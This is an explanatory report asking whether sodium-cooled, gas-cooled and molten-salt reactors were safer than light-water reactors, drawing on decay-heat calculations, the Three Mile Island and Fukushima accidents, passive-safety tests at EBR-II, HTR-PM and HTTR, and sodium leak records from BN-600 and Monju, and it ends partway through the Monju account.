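# Were Passively Safe Reactor Alternatives Safer Than Light-Water Reactors?

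## What is a light-water reactor, and what were the alternatives?

A light-water reactor (LWR) is a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to cool its core and to slow down its neutrons. The word "light" distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. In 2022, 367 of the world's 441 power reactors were LWRs. Engineers have also built reactors that use liquid sodium, helium or molten salt instead of water, and supporters of those designs often say that the industry passed over safer reactors when it settled on the LWR. Much of the argument is about what happens to the fuel once normal cooling fails.

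Power reactors get their heat from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium-235. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, which heat the fuel as they come to a stop in it. The split also releases two or three neutrons. If, on average, one of them splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them rapidly (a scram) stops the reaction. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones split uranium-235 much more readily, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons through repeated collisions. A fluid called the coolant carries heat out of the core.

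A light-water reactor (LWR) uses ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. A pressurized water reactor keeps this water liquid and transfers its heat to a second circuit, which produces steam for the turbine. A boiling water reactor lets the water boil in the core and sends the steam straight to the turbine. Both use uranium oxide fuel, in pellets stacked inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding.

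Because the water is both coolant and moderator, fewer neutrons slow down when it boils away, and the chain reaction weakens. The void coefficient measures how reactivity (roughly, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) changes when coolant boils or escapes. In an LWR it is normally negative. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, used water as coolant but graphite as moderator, so it was not an LWR. Its void coefficient was positive, so boiling increased its power. Sodium-cooled reactors can also have a positive coefficient because they have no moderator.

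### Heat after shutdown

A negative void coefficient does not reduce decay heat, the heat that fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction has stopped. Most fission products are unstable, and control rods cannot stop their decay. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (Gupta and Forget, 2026) puts decay heat at 6 to 7 percent of the power of a reactor with slow neutrons. For a large plant producing 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, that is 180 to 210 MW.

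Precise calculations track thousands of nuclides, but a short formula comes close. Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a teaching note on one such formula, gives it as

$$P(t) = 0.066\,P_0\left[t^{-0.2} - (T+t)^{-0.2}\right]$$

where $P_0$ is the thermal power before shutdown, $t$ the time since shutdown and $T$ the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Take a 3,000 MW core that has run at full power for a year, so that $T$ is about 31.6 million seconds:

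- One second after shutdown, the bracket is 1 − 0.0316 = 0.9684, and the decay heat is about 192 MW.
- After one hour, the bracket is 0.1944 − 0.0316 = 0.1628, and the decay heat is about 32 MW.
- After one day, the bracket is 0.1030 − 0.0316 = 0.0714, and the decay heat is about 14 MW.

The heat falls by more than four fifths in the first hour, then declines slowly. Hokkaido University puts the formula's error at no more than 20 percent from one second to about 12 days after shutdown. Other rules of thumb give higher figures. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, gives 7 percent of reactor power at shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day, or 210, 60 and 30 MW for the same core. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* says textbook formulas are expected to overstate the heat of used fuel,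 but by no more than a factor of two.

That spread hardly changes the cooling problem. At atmospheric pressure, 14 MW boils away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour if the water starts at its boiling point. The total heat the formula gives for the first day would boil off more than 700 tonnes. People or equipment must replace that water, or condense the steam and return it.

An LWR has little margin if this cooling fails. Its fuel rods stand close together and produce a lot of heat in a small volume, and steam removes that heat far less well than liquid water does. Once the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the exposed cladding heats up, swells and bursts. When the zirconium in the cladding gets very hot, it also reacts with steam, which adds more heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel pellets melt. Pressure makes the problem harder because water at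 300°C stays liquid only at more than 80 times atmospheric pressure, so it rushes out through a broken pipe or an open valve and flashes into steam.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania, lost its water in this way on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* traces the accident to a fault in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor's own circuit. The reactor shut itself down at once. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

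Coolant escaped as steam for some time without the operators knowing. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because designers had assumed that the vessel would always be full. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the circuit, and that level was misleadingly high. Fearing that the pressurizer would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started flowing as intended. They also switched off the main coolant pumps because these had begun to vibrate. The water around the core then boiled away.

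About half of the core melted, according to an earlier edition of the NRC account. Some of the molten material reached the bottom of the pressure vessel, the thick steel vessel around the core, but the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, reports in *Three Mile Island Accident* that it did no serious damage there. The vessel was inside the containment, which the NRC defines as a gas-tight shell or other enclosure for confining fission products. The containment stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, but it was not a perfect seal. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* reports 700,000 gallons of radioactive cooling water in the reactor building's basement and in tanks in a neighbouring building. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared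 with 6 for a chest X-ray, and that nobody at the site boundary received as much as 100.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, was much worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed it in its director general's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the site, and the tsunami that followed wrecked most of the plant's own electrical supply. The chain reactions in the three running reactors stopped safely. But with almost all power gone, the operators could not cool the cores or read many of the instruments. They were also slow to lower the pressure in the reactor vessels, which they had to do before they could inject water by other means.

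At Fukushima, fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and hydrogen escaped and exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Operators tried to relieve the pressure in the containments of the three units whose fuel had melted by venting gas, which itself released radioactivity. They succeeded at Units 1 and 3 but not at Unit 2, and all three containments eventually failed and leaked. A containment can withstand only limited pressure, and nothing was removing the heat that drove the pressure up.

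Fukushima released far more radioactive material than Three Mile Island. For iodine-131, a fission product that collects in the thyroid, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research's *Table of Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (2009, later updated) lists releases of 13 to 17 curies at Three Mile Island and 2.4 million at Fukushima. The Fukushima figure is an early estimate that covers only the first two weeks, but no plausible correction would close a more than 100,000-fold difference.

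Japan evacuated more than 100,000 people, many of whom still could not go home four years later. The IAEA found no early radiation injuries among workers or the public. Like the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, it expected no discernible rise in radiation-related disease among the public. So most of the visible harm to the public came from displacement and contamination, which a count of radiation deaths would not include.

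### The three alternatives

The alternatives use different coolants, and with them different fuels, pressures and temperatures. Lyman (2021), in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better*, points out that most designs now marketed as advanced descend from proposals many decades old, and that the liquid-metal-cooled fast reactor is older than the LWR. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and criticizes these designs, but his basic descriptions of them are not in dispute.

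A sodium-cooled fast reactor (SFR) uses liquid sodium as its coolant. Sodium barely slows neutrons, so the chain reaction runs on fast ones. It boils at 883°C, hundreds of degrees above the reactor's working temperature, so it stays liquid without high pressure. Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water.

A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (HTGR) uses helium, a chemically inert gas, as its coolant and graphite as its moderator. Its fuel, called TRISO, consists of small uranium kernels, each sealed in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. These particles sit either in fixed graphite blocks or in balls, called pebbles, that move through the core.

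In this report, a molten-salt reactor (MSR) is one whose fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that flows through the core and carries the heat away. Some versions have a graphite moderator and others run on fast neutrons.

| Reactor | Coolant | Fuel | Pressure | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWR | Ordinary water | Uranium oxide pellets in metal tubes | High | About 300°C |
| SFR | Liquid sodium | Solid oxide, metal alloy or nitride | Near atmospheric | About 500°C |
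| HTGR | Helium gas | TRISO particles in graphite blocks or pebbles | High | Up to about 800°C |
| MSR | The fuel salt itself | Uranium or other fuel dissolved in fluoride or chloride salt | Near atmospheric | 650°C or more |

The LWR's lead began with the nuclear submarine programme that the US Navy set up after the Second World War under Hyman Rickover, then a captain. The Navy chose pressurized water for its first nuclear submarine, the USS *Nautilus*, because the reactor was compact and its coolant would not react with seawater. Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, but the United States could enrich uranium in the plants it had built for its weapons. The naval programme then supplied the design for the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Manufacturers entered the civilian market with experience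 of water-cooled reactors but not of other types. Economists have since cited this head start as a case of technological lock-in. The US government also supported demonstration plants of several other designs. Lyman recounts that owners gave up on some of them after operating trouble, as with the Fort St. Vrain HTGR in Colorado, or after a serious accident, as with the Fermi-1 SFR in Michigan.

### Passive and inherent safety

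Supporters of the alternatives often call them passively or inherently safe, two terms that advertising has blurred. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) was an attempt to define them clearly. A plant is inherently safe against a hazard if its designers eliminated that hazard through their choice of materials or physics. A plant with nothing combustible in it, for example, is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong.

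The term "inherently safe" applies to one hazard at a time. Liquid sodium coolant, for example, removes the hazard of high pressure but introduces a chemical one. A reactor's other hazards include its fission products and their decay heat, a runaway chain reaction, and high temperature. The IAEA's consultants said it appeared impossible to remove every hazard from a power reactor of practical size, and they advised against calling any whole plant "inherently safe". They also wanted definitions strict enough that nobody could have applied them to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl before the accidents there.

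Passive safety deals with the hazards that remain in a design. A passive system uses gravity, natural convection, stored energy or the properties of materials, and needs no operators or outside power. An active system, such as an electric pump, depends on external power, signals or forces. The IAEA distinguishes four grades of passivity. The highest grade covers components with no moving parts or fluids, such as fuel cladding. In the second grade, only a fluid moves. The third includes systems with moving mechanical parts, such as check valves. The lowest grade allows a signal or a battery-powered valve to start a process that then runs by itself. Control rods that fall by gravity after a trip signal belong to this grade, so ordinary LWRs contain passive systems too.

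Passive safety systems can still fail, because a valve can stick or a pipe can crack without any loss of power. The IAEA's consultants wrote that passivity is "not synonymous with reliability or availability". They also saw an advantage in active systems, which operators can adjust more precisely during an accident.

Containment is similarly hard to define. Some designers, especially of HTGRs, propose a functional containment, which is a set of barriers, such as the coatings on the fuel, that the regulator accepts in place of a leak-tight, pressure-resistant building. Whether these barriers protect as well as the building depends on how well the coatings hold.

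Engineers compare designs numerically using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the expected frequency of accidents from the chances that individual parts, systems and people fail. One common result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents for each year a reactor operates. A frequency of one in 10,000 across 400 reactors would mean one such accident every 25 years on average. The calculation covers only the failures that analysts thought to include. The IAEA found that the assessments for Fukushima had left out flooding inside the plant and had been optimistic about how people would perform. The operator had made trial calculations of tsunami heights close to those of March 2011, but had not yet acted on them.

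### What "safer" could mean

"Were the alternatives safer?" combines three questions, and a design can do well on one and badly on another. One is whether a severe accident is less likely. Core damage frequency is meant to measure this for an LWR, but it applies poorly to an MSR, whose fuel is normally liquid.

Another is whether a severe accident does less harm when it happens. Three Mile Island and Fukushima both damaged LWR cores, but Fukushima emptied whole towns. For the alternatives, the harm depends on how much radioactivity the fuel or salt retains, what could carry the rest outside, and what barriers would block it.

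Another question is whether the alternatives' whole fuel cycle, from enrichment to waste, is less risky. LWRs run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235. Many of the alternatives would need HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and others would use plutonium recovered by reprocessing, the chemical separation of used fuel. MSRs generally need a chemical plant on site to treat their radioactive fuel. Lyman concludes that nearly all the non-water designs now on offer improve too little on the LWR to justify their risks, but also that today's LWRs remain far too vulnerable to another Fukushima. The LWR's fuel cycle carries a weapons risk too, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

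## What did passive safety promise, and what have the tests shown?

At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the chain reactions stopped, but fuel still melted because too little decay heat left the core. Supporters of SFRs and HTGRs promise that in such an accident, decay heat will leave the core without pumps, electricity or operators, and the chain reaction will die down by itself even if the control rods never go in. Engineers have tested both promises on working reactors by turning off the cooling and recording the temperatures. MSR designers rely mainly on a tank into which the liquid fuel can drain.

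### How a sodium-cooled core protects itself

The case for the SFR begins with its low pressure. A broken pipe would spill sodium but would not empty the reactor in a rush of steam, the way one can in an LWR. Many SFRs also have the core, main pumps and heat exchangers in a single pool of sodium. EBR-II (Experimental Breeder Reactor II), a small SFR that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho until 1994, held its pool in a double-walled tank whose outer wall could catch a leak from the inner one.

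Sodium also has a wide margin to boiling. *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience* (Flanagan, 2019) reports that sodium left the core at 527°C in the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), an American test reactor, and at 545°C in France's Superphénix, the largest SFR ever built. Both temperatures are more than 300°C below sodium's boiling point. Water leaving the core of a pressurized water reactor is typically within a few tens of degrees of boiling, even at high pressure.

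As the core gets hotter it expands, and the expansion weakens the chain reaction. The fuel rods lengthen, the steel structure around them spreads, and the sodium between them becomes less dense. In a small core these changes let more neutrons escape before they can split another nucleus, although in a large core the less dense sodium can strengthen the chain reaction instead. The control rod shafts also lengthen, pushing the rods deeper into the core. Planchon, Singer and colleagues (1985), in *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests*, attributed about half of EBR-II's response to the expansion of sodium and steel, and about a quarter each to the fuel and the control rods.

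Natural circulation then removes the decay heat. EBR-II's heat exchanger stood higher than its core. Hot sodium rose from the core, cooled and became denser in the exchanger, and sank back into the pool. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, describe a severe test of this on 20 June 1984, when operators scrammed the reactor from full power and cut off its coolant pumps at the same moment. The main pumps took about 50 seconds to stop. The core cooled at first, warmed again as the flow slowed, and then cooled steadily once the difference in density began to circulate the sodium.

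### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

The 1984 test still relied on the control rods. On 3 April 1986, Argonne ran two tests without them, both starting from EBR-II's full power of 62.5 MW of heat. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how Argonne ran them.

Long before that morning, operators had begun with 18 milder runs, the first at 17 percent power. For the full-power loss of flow, they bypassed the scrams that falling flow would normally trigger. They then cut the electricity to the main pumps and to the pump of the secondary circuit, which carries heat from the pool to the steam generators. A small battery-powered auxiliary pump kept running, as it would in a blackout. The main pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. Flow at first fell faster than power, so the core heated up and expanded, which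 reduced its power. Temperatures peaked after about a minute and a half, then fell back towards their normal values.

The team had calculated that the hottest fuel cladding might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainties. That was about 80°C below sodium's boiling point but well above the reactor's usual limit of 715°C for such events. To justify exceeding the limit, they heated fuel samples in furnaces and ran one fuel assembly hot in the reactor until it failed. In the test, nothing in the core broke, and the sodium temperatures in an instrumented assembly agreed well with the prediction, though the peak temperature of the hottest cladding is known only from calculation.

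The second test removed the heat sink. Operators stopped the secondary sodium, so that almost no heat could leave the pool, and kept the emergency coolers from opening. The pool warmed, and warmer sodium entered the core from below and expanded the steel grid that supports the fuel. A short calculation gives the rise in temperature that ends the chain reaction. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, where one dollar above a steady chain reaction is enough for power to multiply within a fraction of a second. Going from full power to zero gave EBR-II back 30 cents of reactivity, because the fuel and its surroundings shrank as they cooled. Each degree Celsius of warming in the incoming sodium took away about 0.72 cents. The two effects cancel when

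$$\Delta T = \frac{0.30}{0.0072} \approx 42\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

The measurements matched. Fission had nearly stopped by the time the incoming sodium had warmed by about 42°C. *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant* gives 45°C. The top of the core never got hotter than it had been at full power.

Planchon and colleagues report that automatic shutdown protection remained in place during both tests that day, although Idaho National Laboratory's account says operators took the shutdown systems out of service. During the loss of flow, a special scram would have dropped the control rods if the instrumented assembly had overheated. The ordinary scrams stayed active during the loss of heat sink, and the reactor never reached their trip points. The team also disconnected the motors that move the control rods, because an accidental rod withdrawal during the loss of flow could easily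 have overpowered the feedback from expansion.

The result also depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. Argonne had modified the pump controls so that the spinning motor-generator sets kept driving the pumps for longer. In a run from full power with the slowdown extended to 300 seconds and the auxiliary pump off, the calculated peak was only 672°C. The calculations also showed that a sudden stop of both pumps at high power would have required a scram. Even so, with metal fuel and slowly stopping pumps, a working power reactor survived two accidents that engineers had always relied on control rods to end.

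### How a gas-cooled core protects itself

An HTGR's fuel is spread thinly through a large mass of graphite, and the design does not rely on a large pool of coolant. The HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two pebble-bed reactors, produces about 3.2 MW of heat per cubic metre of core, roughly one thirtieth of the figure for a pressurized water reactor, according to its researchers, quoted in Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. Each cubic metre therefore produces little decay heat after a shutdown. Graphite absorbs a lot of heat for each degree it warms, so the core heats up over many hours, and the graphite does not melt at the temperatures of such an accident.

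Meanwhile, heat moves outwards from pebble to pebble by conduction and radiation, crosses the graphite reflector around the core, and leaves through the steel wall of the reactor vessel. A cooling system in the surrounding cavity then removes it. For a module that has run at 200 MW for a year, the decay heat formula used earlier gives about 13 MW one second after shutdown, about 2 MW after an hour and 0.9 MW after a day. The hotter the core gets, the more heat flows out through the wall. The core temperature peaks when this heat loss equals the falling decay heat. Designers must keep the peak below about 1,620°C, the limit up to which the researchers say TRISO particles have proved able to hold their fission products.

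The chain reaction also weakens as the core heats up. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, captures more neutrons when it is hot (the Doppler effect), leaving fewer to split atoms.

All this works only if the core stays small. Doubling every dimension of a core at the same power density produces eight times the heat but only four times the outer surface, and it puts the centre farther from the wall. The HTR-PM's designers therefore limited the power, power density and diameter of each module. Each module produces 250 MW of heat, so an operator needs 12 of them to match one 3,000 MW LWR.

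### Cooling tests at the AVR, the HTR-PM and the HTTR

An early test took place at Germany's AVR, a 46 MW pebble-bed reactor at Jülich whose cooling circuit later turned out to be heavily contaminated. Bader, Lapins and colleagues (2011) describe the test in *Validation and Application of 3D-Methods for the Design and Safety Analysis*. To simulate a complete loss of pressure from a leak, the operators stopped adding fresh pebbles until the power had dropped to 4 MW, lowered the helium pressure from 10.8 bar to 1 bar, and switched off the circulators that drive the gas. A core running at 4 MW produces little decay heat, so they used the control rods to hold fission at the level that decay heat would have supplied in a real leak.

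The test lasted about 120 hours. In a computer reconstruction by Bader and colleagues, the hottest solid material was at 965°C at the end, and calculated temperatures elsewhere differed from measured ones by up to 50°C. But water kept flowing through the steam generator as a precaution and removed much of the heat. Thermometer readings at matching positions around the core also differed by more than 100°C before the test began, which the researchers could not fully explain.

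The HTR-PM tests were far closer to a real accident. Tsinghua University researchers ran one on each module, in August and September 2023. According to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an analysis by the German reactor safety organization GRS, each module was running at 200 MW, or 80 percent of its design power, when the operators cut the electricity. That stopped the helium blowers and feedwater pumps, and the operators isolated the steam generator so that no heat could leave through it. The reactor scrammed. After that, the operators controlled only the helium pressure, to protect equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that temperatures stabilized in about 35 hours and that the fuel did not deteriorate. None of these accounts gives a peak fuel temperature.

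Dalton (2024), in *Critical Cooling Test On Shidao Bay-1 Nuclear Plant A Success, Says Researchers*, reports the team's conclusion that plants without the risk of a dangerous meltdown should be possible. The evidence is good for the loss of cooling they tested. A large LWR with no power and no heat sink would have boiled its core dry well within 35 hours.

The HTR-PM tests showed only that decay heat could escape, because the control rods had gone in. On 27 March 2024, a test at Japan's HTTR, a 30 MW reactor with fixed graphite blocks, showed that power could also fall without the rods. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that operators stopped every helium circulator at full power and deliberately kept the control rods out. Power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes. It rose again about 14 hours later, because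 the core had cooled and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. Power then settled at about 1.2 percent, with the fuel at a calculated 800°C. The reactor was safe but still running, so someone would eventually have had to insert the rods to shut it down.

The vessel's cooling system, which pumps water through panels around the reactor, stayed on during that test. According to JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests*, operators switched off both the circulators and the vessel cooling only in a 2022 run, which started from 9 MW.

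| Test | Starting heat output | Switched off | Control rods | Peak temperature | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, loss of flow (1986) | 62.5 MW, full power | Main and secondary pumps | Out | Cladding up to 802°C (predicted) | Peak after about 90 seconds |
| EBR-II, loss of heat sink (1986) | 62.5 MW, full power | Secondary pump | Out | No rise at the top of the core | Until the pool had warmed by about 42°C |
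| AVR | 4 MW of 46 MW | Helium circulators | Used to imitate decay heat | 965°C (calculated) | About 120 hours |
| HTR-PM, two modules (2023) | 200 MW of 250 MW each | Blowers and feedwater pumps | In | No figure in the accounts cited | About 35 hours to stabilize |
| HTTR (2024) | 30 MW, full power | Helium circulators | Out | Fuel below 1,600°C, later about 800°C (calculated) | Power returned after about 14 hours |

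### Conditions the tests did not cover

EBR-II produced about one fiftieth of the heat of the 3,000 MW Superphénix. Planchon and colleagues calculated that larger SFRs would respond in much the same way, but only with metal fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so it runs not much hotter than the sodium around it. Ceramic oxide conducts heat badly and gets very hot inside, so it cools by a large amount when the power drops. The Doppler effect then weakens and the core regains a lot of reactivity, which is cancelled only if the sodium stays much hotter. Planchon and colleagues therefore expected a much less favourable response from oxide, the fuel of the FFTF and of Japan's Monju reactor. Operators of the 400 MW FFTF did run passive safety tests with oxide fuel, but for a loss of flow without scram they added gas expansion modules, which reduce reactivity when the pumps stop.

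The team planned the 1986 tests so that the sodium would not boil, and it never did. The results therefore cannot settle what a large core would do if boiling began. IAEA's *Liquid Metal Cooled Reactors* (2007) records that engineers at Britain's Dounreay Fast Reactor deliberately boiled coolant near the end of the reactor's life, but in instrumented test rigs.

For an HTGR, the comparable gap is air or water entering the core, where either would oxidize the hot graphite. GRS considers it relatively unlikely that much air would enter early, because the circuit would have to leak in two places at once for air to flow through it as through a chimney. Water could enter more easily. The steam side of the HTR-PM's steam generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube would send steam towards the core. The steam would raise the reactivity and attack the graphite, and the added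 pressure could open the safety valves. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and made it possible to isolate it. The 2023 tests did not cover air or water entry, since the circuit stayed closed and the steam generator stayed intact. GRS therefore describes the HTR-PM as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics but, like the IAEA in 1991, rejects "inherently safe" as a label for a whole plant.

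Every one of these reactors was also in good order when its test began. Shortly before the final runs, Argonne's team measured EBR-II's feedbacks and the slowdown of its pumps again to confirm that both matched their calculations, a check that can't be made just before an accident. At Fukushima the blackout came with an earthquake and a flood, but no test combined lost cooling with a shaken core, bent ducts or broken pipes, and none began with damaged fuel. Feedback from the whole core also does little to protect a single assembly that loses its coolant. In the Fermi-1 SFR, fuel melted in two assemblies because a loose metal plate had blocked their coolant, while the reactor was running at only a fraction of its power.

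### How a passive system can fail with nothing broken

A pump either runs or stops, and engineers can count how often it stops. Natural circulation can fall short in a different way. Every component may be intact and the flow may still be too weak. The pressure that drives it is

$$\Delta p = (\rho_{\text{cold}} - \rho_{\text{hot}})\,g\,h$$

where the two densities are those of the cold and hot fluid, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height over which they differ. In EBR-II, the inlet of the heat exchanger was about 5.5 metres above that of the core. Sodium that is 100°C hotter is about 24 kg per cubic metre lighter, which gives a driving pressure of about 1,300 pascals. The main pumps supplied about 500,000. Since flow falls roughly with the square root of pressure, the sodium would still move at around 5 percent of its normal rate, which is about right for decay heat.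 But with so little pressure available, a rough surface or a partly blocked channel matters far more than it would with the pumps on.

Planchon and colleagues wrote in 1985 that engineers make active systems reliable by installing several different ones, so that one can take over if another fails, while the reliability of a passive feature depends on the quality of its design, manufacture and supporting tests. They thought it worthwhile to rely on passive features instead, because layers of backup systems make a plant hard to build and maintain.

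Argonne later tried to quantify this for PRISM, an SFR designed by GE Hitachi. In *A Mechanistic Reliability Assessment of RVACS and Metal Fuel Inherent Reactivity Feedback*, Grabaskas, Brunett and colleagues (2017) examined two passive features. One is a cooling system in which outside air flows down around the reactor, warms against the steel vessel that encloses it, and rises through stacks. The outlet stacks in the model are 18.6 metres tall. With air at 28°C outside and 125°C inside, the formula above gives a pressure of about 50 pascals for the stacks alone, roughly that of a 35 km/h wind.

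The analysts listed 66 ways in which the air cooling could fail or get worse. Snow could cover the inlets, floodwater could fill the bottom of the shaft, or a worker could leave a maintenance plug in a stack. High wind could disrupt the airflow. The vessel's surface could change with age and radiate less heat. The analysts reduced the list to six quantities, such as the open area of the ducts and the air temperature, and gave each a normal, a degraded and a highly degraded value. They then simulated all $3^6 = 729$ combinations.

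They then assigned each combination a probability. For the air temperature, they gave 28°C a probability of 0.99, 38°C one of 0.0099 and 48°C one of 0.0001. A single degraded quantity hardly ever caused failure. The vessel surfaces, for example, had to lose more than 80 percent of their ability to radiate heat. Fuel damage usually required several bad values together, and the analysts found it very unlikely. That result depends on how they treated shared causes. Multiplying small probabilities is correct for independent faults, but a single earthquake could narrow the ducts, crack the walls between hot and cold air and bring down a stack.

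The other feature was PRISM's feedback from expansion when the control rods fail. The physics of this feedback was uncertain, and the analysts put the standard uncertainty for the core's sideways expansion at 50 percent because it depends on how the fuel assemblies bend and press against each other. They first drew 5,000 random sets of values for each type of accident. Because a sample of that size cannot resolve probabilities below about 1 in 5,000, they ran 4,096 more combinations weighted towards bad values. Most had good outcomes, although the published plots for a loss of flow omit one case in which a fuel pin failed. The analysis also assumed that operators would fully shut the reactor down within 12 hours.

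The simulations deserve to be taken seriously. Argonne National Laboratory's *SAS4A/SASSYS-1 Validation with EBR-II Tests Performed During the SHRT Testing Program* checked their computer program against the EBR-II experiments and found good agreement for flow, power and temperature. The choice of inputs is less reliable than the program. Grabaskas and colleagues warn that analysts' knowledge and opinions bias the result by affecting which values they sample and how likely they consider each one. Grabaskas and colleagues themselves simply assumed a 1 percent chance that all of PRISM's gas expansion modules would fail together. They also withheld the detailed results as proprietary, so outside engineers can examine the method but not check the results.

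## How dangerous have sodium-cooled reactors been in practice?

An SFR can cool itself passively only while its sodium stays inside the pipes and vessels. Sodium has leaked almost every year, and some leaks shut a plant down for months or years, but they exposed the public to hardly any radiation. A runaway chain reaction is a rarer danger that is harder to judge from past operation, and it is central to the dispute over Natrium, an SFR under construction in Wyoming.

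### Sodium, air and water

Liquid sodium at reactor temperature catches fire when it touches air. It burns with low flames and a thick white smoke of sodium oxide, which combines with moisture to form caustic soda. A kilogram of sodium gives off about 9 megajoules, a fifth of the heat from a kilogram of petrol. Firefighters can't use water on it, so they smother it with powder or nitrogen, or let it run into a covered pan where it uses up the oxygen. Designers line the floors with steel because hot sodium reacts with the water in concrete.

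The reaction with water is almost instantaneous. For each mole of water at 500°C it is

$$\mathrm{Na + H_2O \rightarrow NaOH + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_2} + 162\ \text{kJ}$$

One kilogram of water reacting with sodium produces about 9 MJ of heat and more than 600 litres of hydrogen, measured at 0°C and atmospheric pressure. In a steam generator, only the wall of a steel tube separates the sodium from the water and steam. The steam is at much higher pressure than the sodium, so a crack in the tube sends a jet of steam into the sodium.

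Sodium that passes through the core also becomes radioactive. Some of its atoms absorb a neutron and turn into sodium-24, which has a half-life of 15 hours and emits penetrating gamma rays. Designers therefore put an intermediate circuit of clean sodium between the radioactive primary sodium and the steam. If a steam generator tube breaks, the water reacts only with clean sodium. Primary sodium can still leak from pipes that carry it out of the vessel for purification. A pressure pulse from a steam generator can also travel back towards the heat exchanger that separates the clean and radioactive sodium, and a fire in the intermediate circuit can damage equipment that removes decay heat.

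### Twenty-seven leaks at BN-600

The most detailed account of leaks comes from BN-600, a Russian reactor that has supplied up to 600 MW of electricity since 1980. Its engineers described them in the IAEA's *Unusual occurrences during LMFR operation* (2000), a collection of papers by people who ran or designed such plants. In 17 years they counted 27 sodium leaks, five of them involving radioactive sodium. They also counted 14 fires. In 21 cases no more than 10 kg escaped. The other six were larger:

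| Date | Where the sodium escaped | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | Sodium delivery system | Failed flange joint | 50 kg |
| August 1981 | Steam generator valve | Failed flange joint | 300 kg |
| July 1982 | Steam generator valve | Failed flange joint | 30 kg |
| December 1990 | Steam generator drain pipe | Manufacturing fault | 600 kg |
| October 1993 | Primary purification pipe | Cracks from thermal stress | 1,000 kg |
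| May 1994 | Heat exchanger drain pipe | Workers cut the pipe before the sodium had frozen | 650 kg |

The October 1993 leak at BN-600 was the most serious because the sodium was radioactive. *Metal Fire Implications for Advanced Reactors, Part 1* (Olivier, Radel and colleagues, 2007) traces it to a valve that was not fully tightened. Sodium at 130°C mixed with sodium at 270°C, and the changing temperatures cracked the pipe near a weld. Detectors in the ventilation duct triggered the isolation valves, but radiation in the stack kept rising until the operators isolated the whole purification system and shut the reactor down. About 10 curies escaped from the plant, compared with 2 to 10 curies a day in normal operation, though not necessarily of the same substances. Monitoring found no contamination off the site.

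Russian engineers reviewed 61 leaks at BN-600 and two other reactors and attributed about a third to mistakes by operating or repair staff. Sodium is solid below 98°C and expands when it melts, so workers have to thaw a frozen pipe from an open end. When they heated the wrong section first, the trapped sodium burst pipes, valves and pumps.

France had a similar experience. *Caloporteur sodium* (Sauvage 2012), a review for the utility EDF, counts 32 leaks at the Phénix prototype and five at Superphénix, and estimates that each power reactor averaged about one leak a year. Most were small, and staff found them quickly. BN-600 still produced over 70 percent of its maximum possible output in its first 17 years, so a well-prepared operator can keep a reactor productive despite leaks.

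### Monju, December 1995

Monju, a 280 MW prototype on the Sea of Japan coast, leaked less sodium than BN-600 had in 1993, and none of it was radioactive. At 19:47 on 8 December 1995, during tests at 40 percent power, a high-temperature alarm and a smoke alarm sounded together. The operators thought the leak was small and began a normal, gradual shutdown. When they saw more smoke, they tripped the reactor at 21:20. They did not start draining the leaking circuit until 22:55 and finished at 00:15. By then about 640 kg had escaped.

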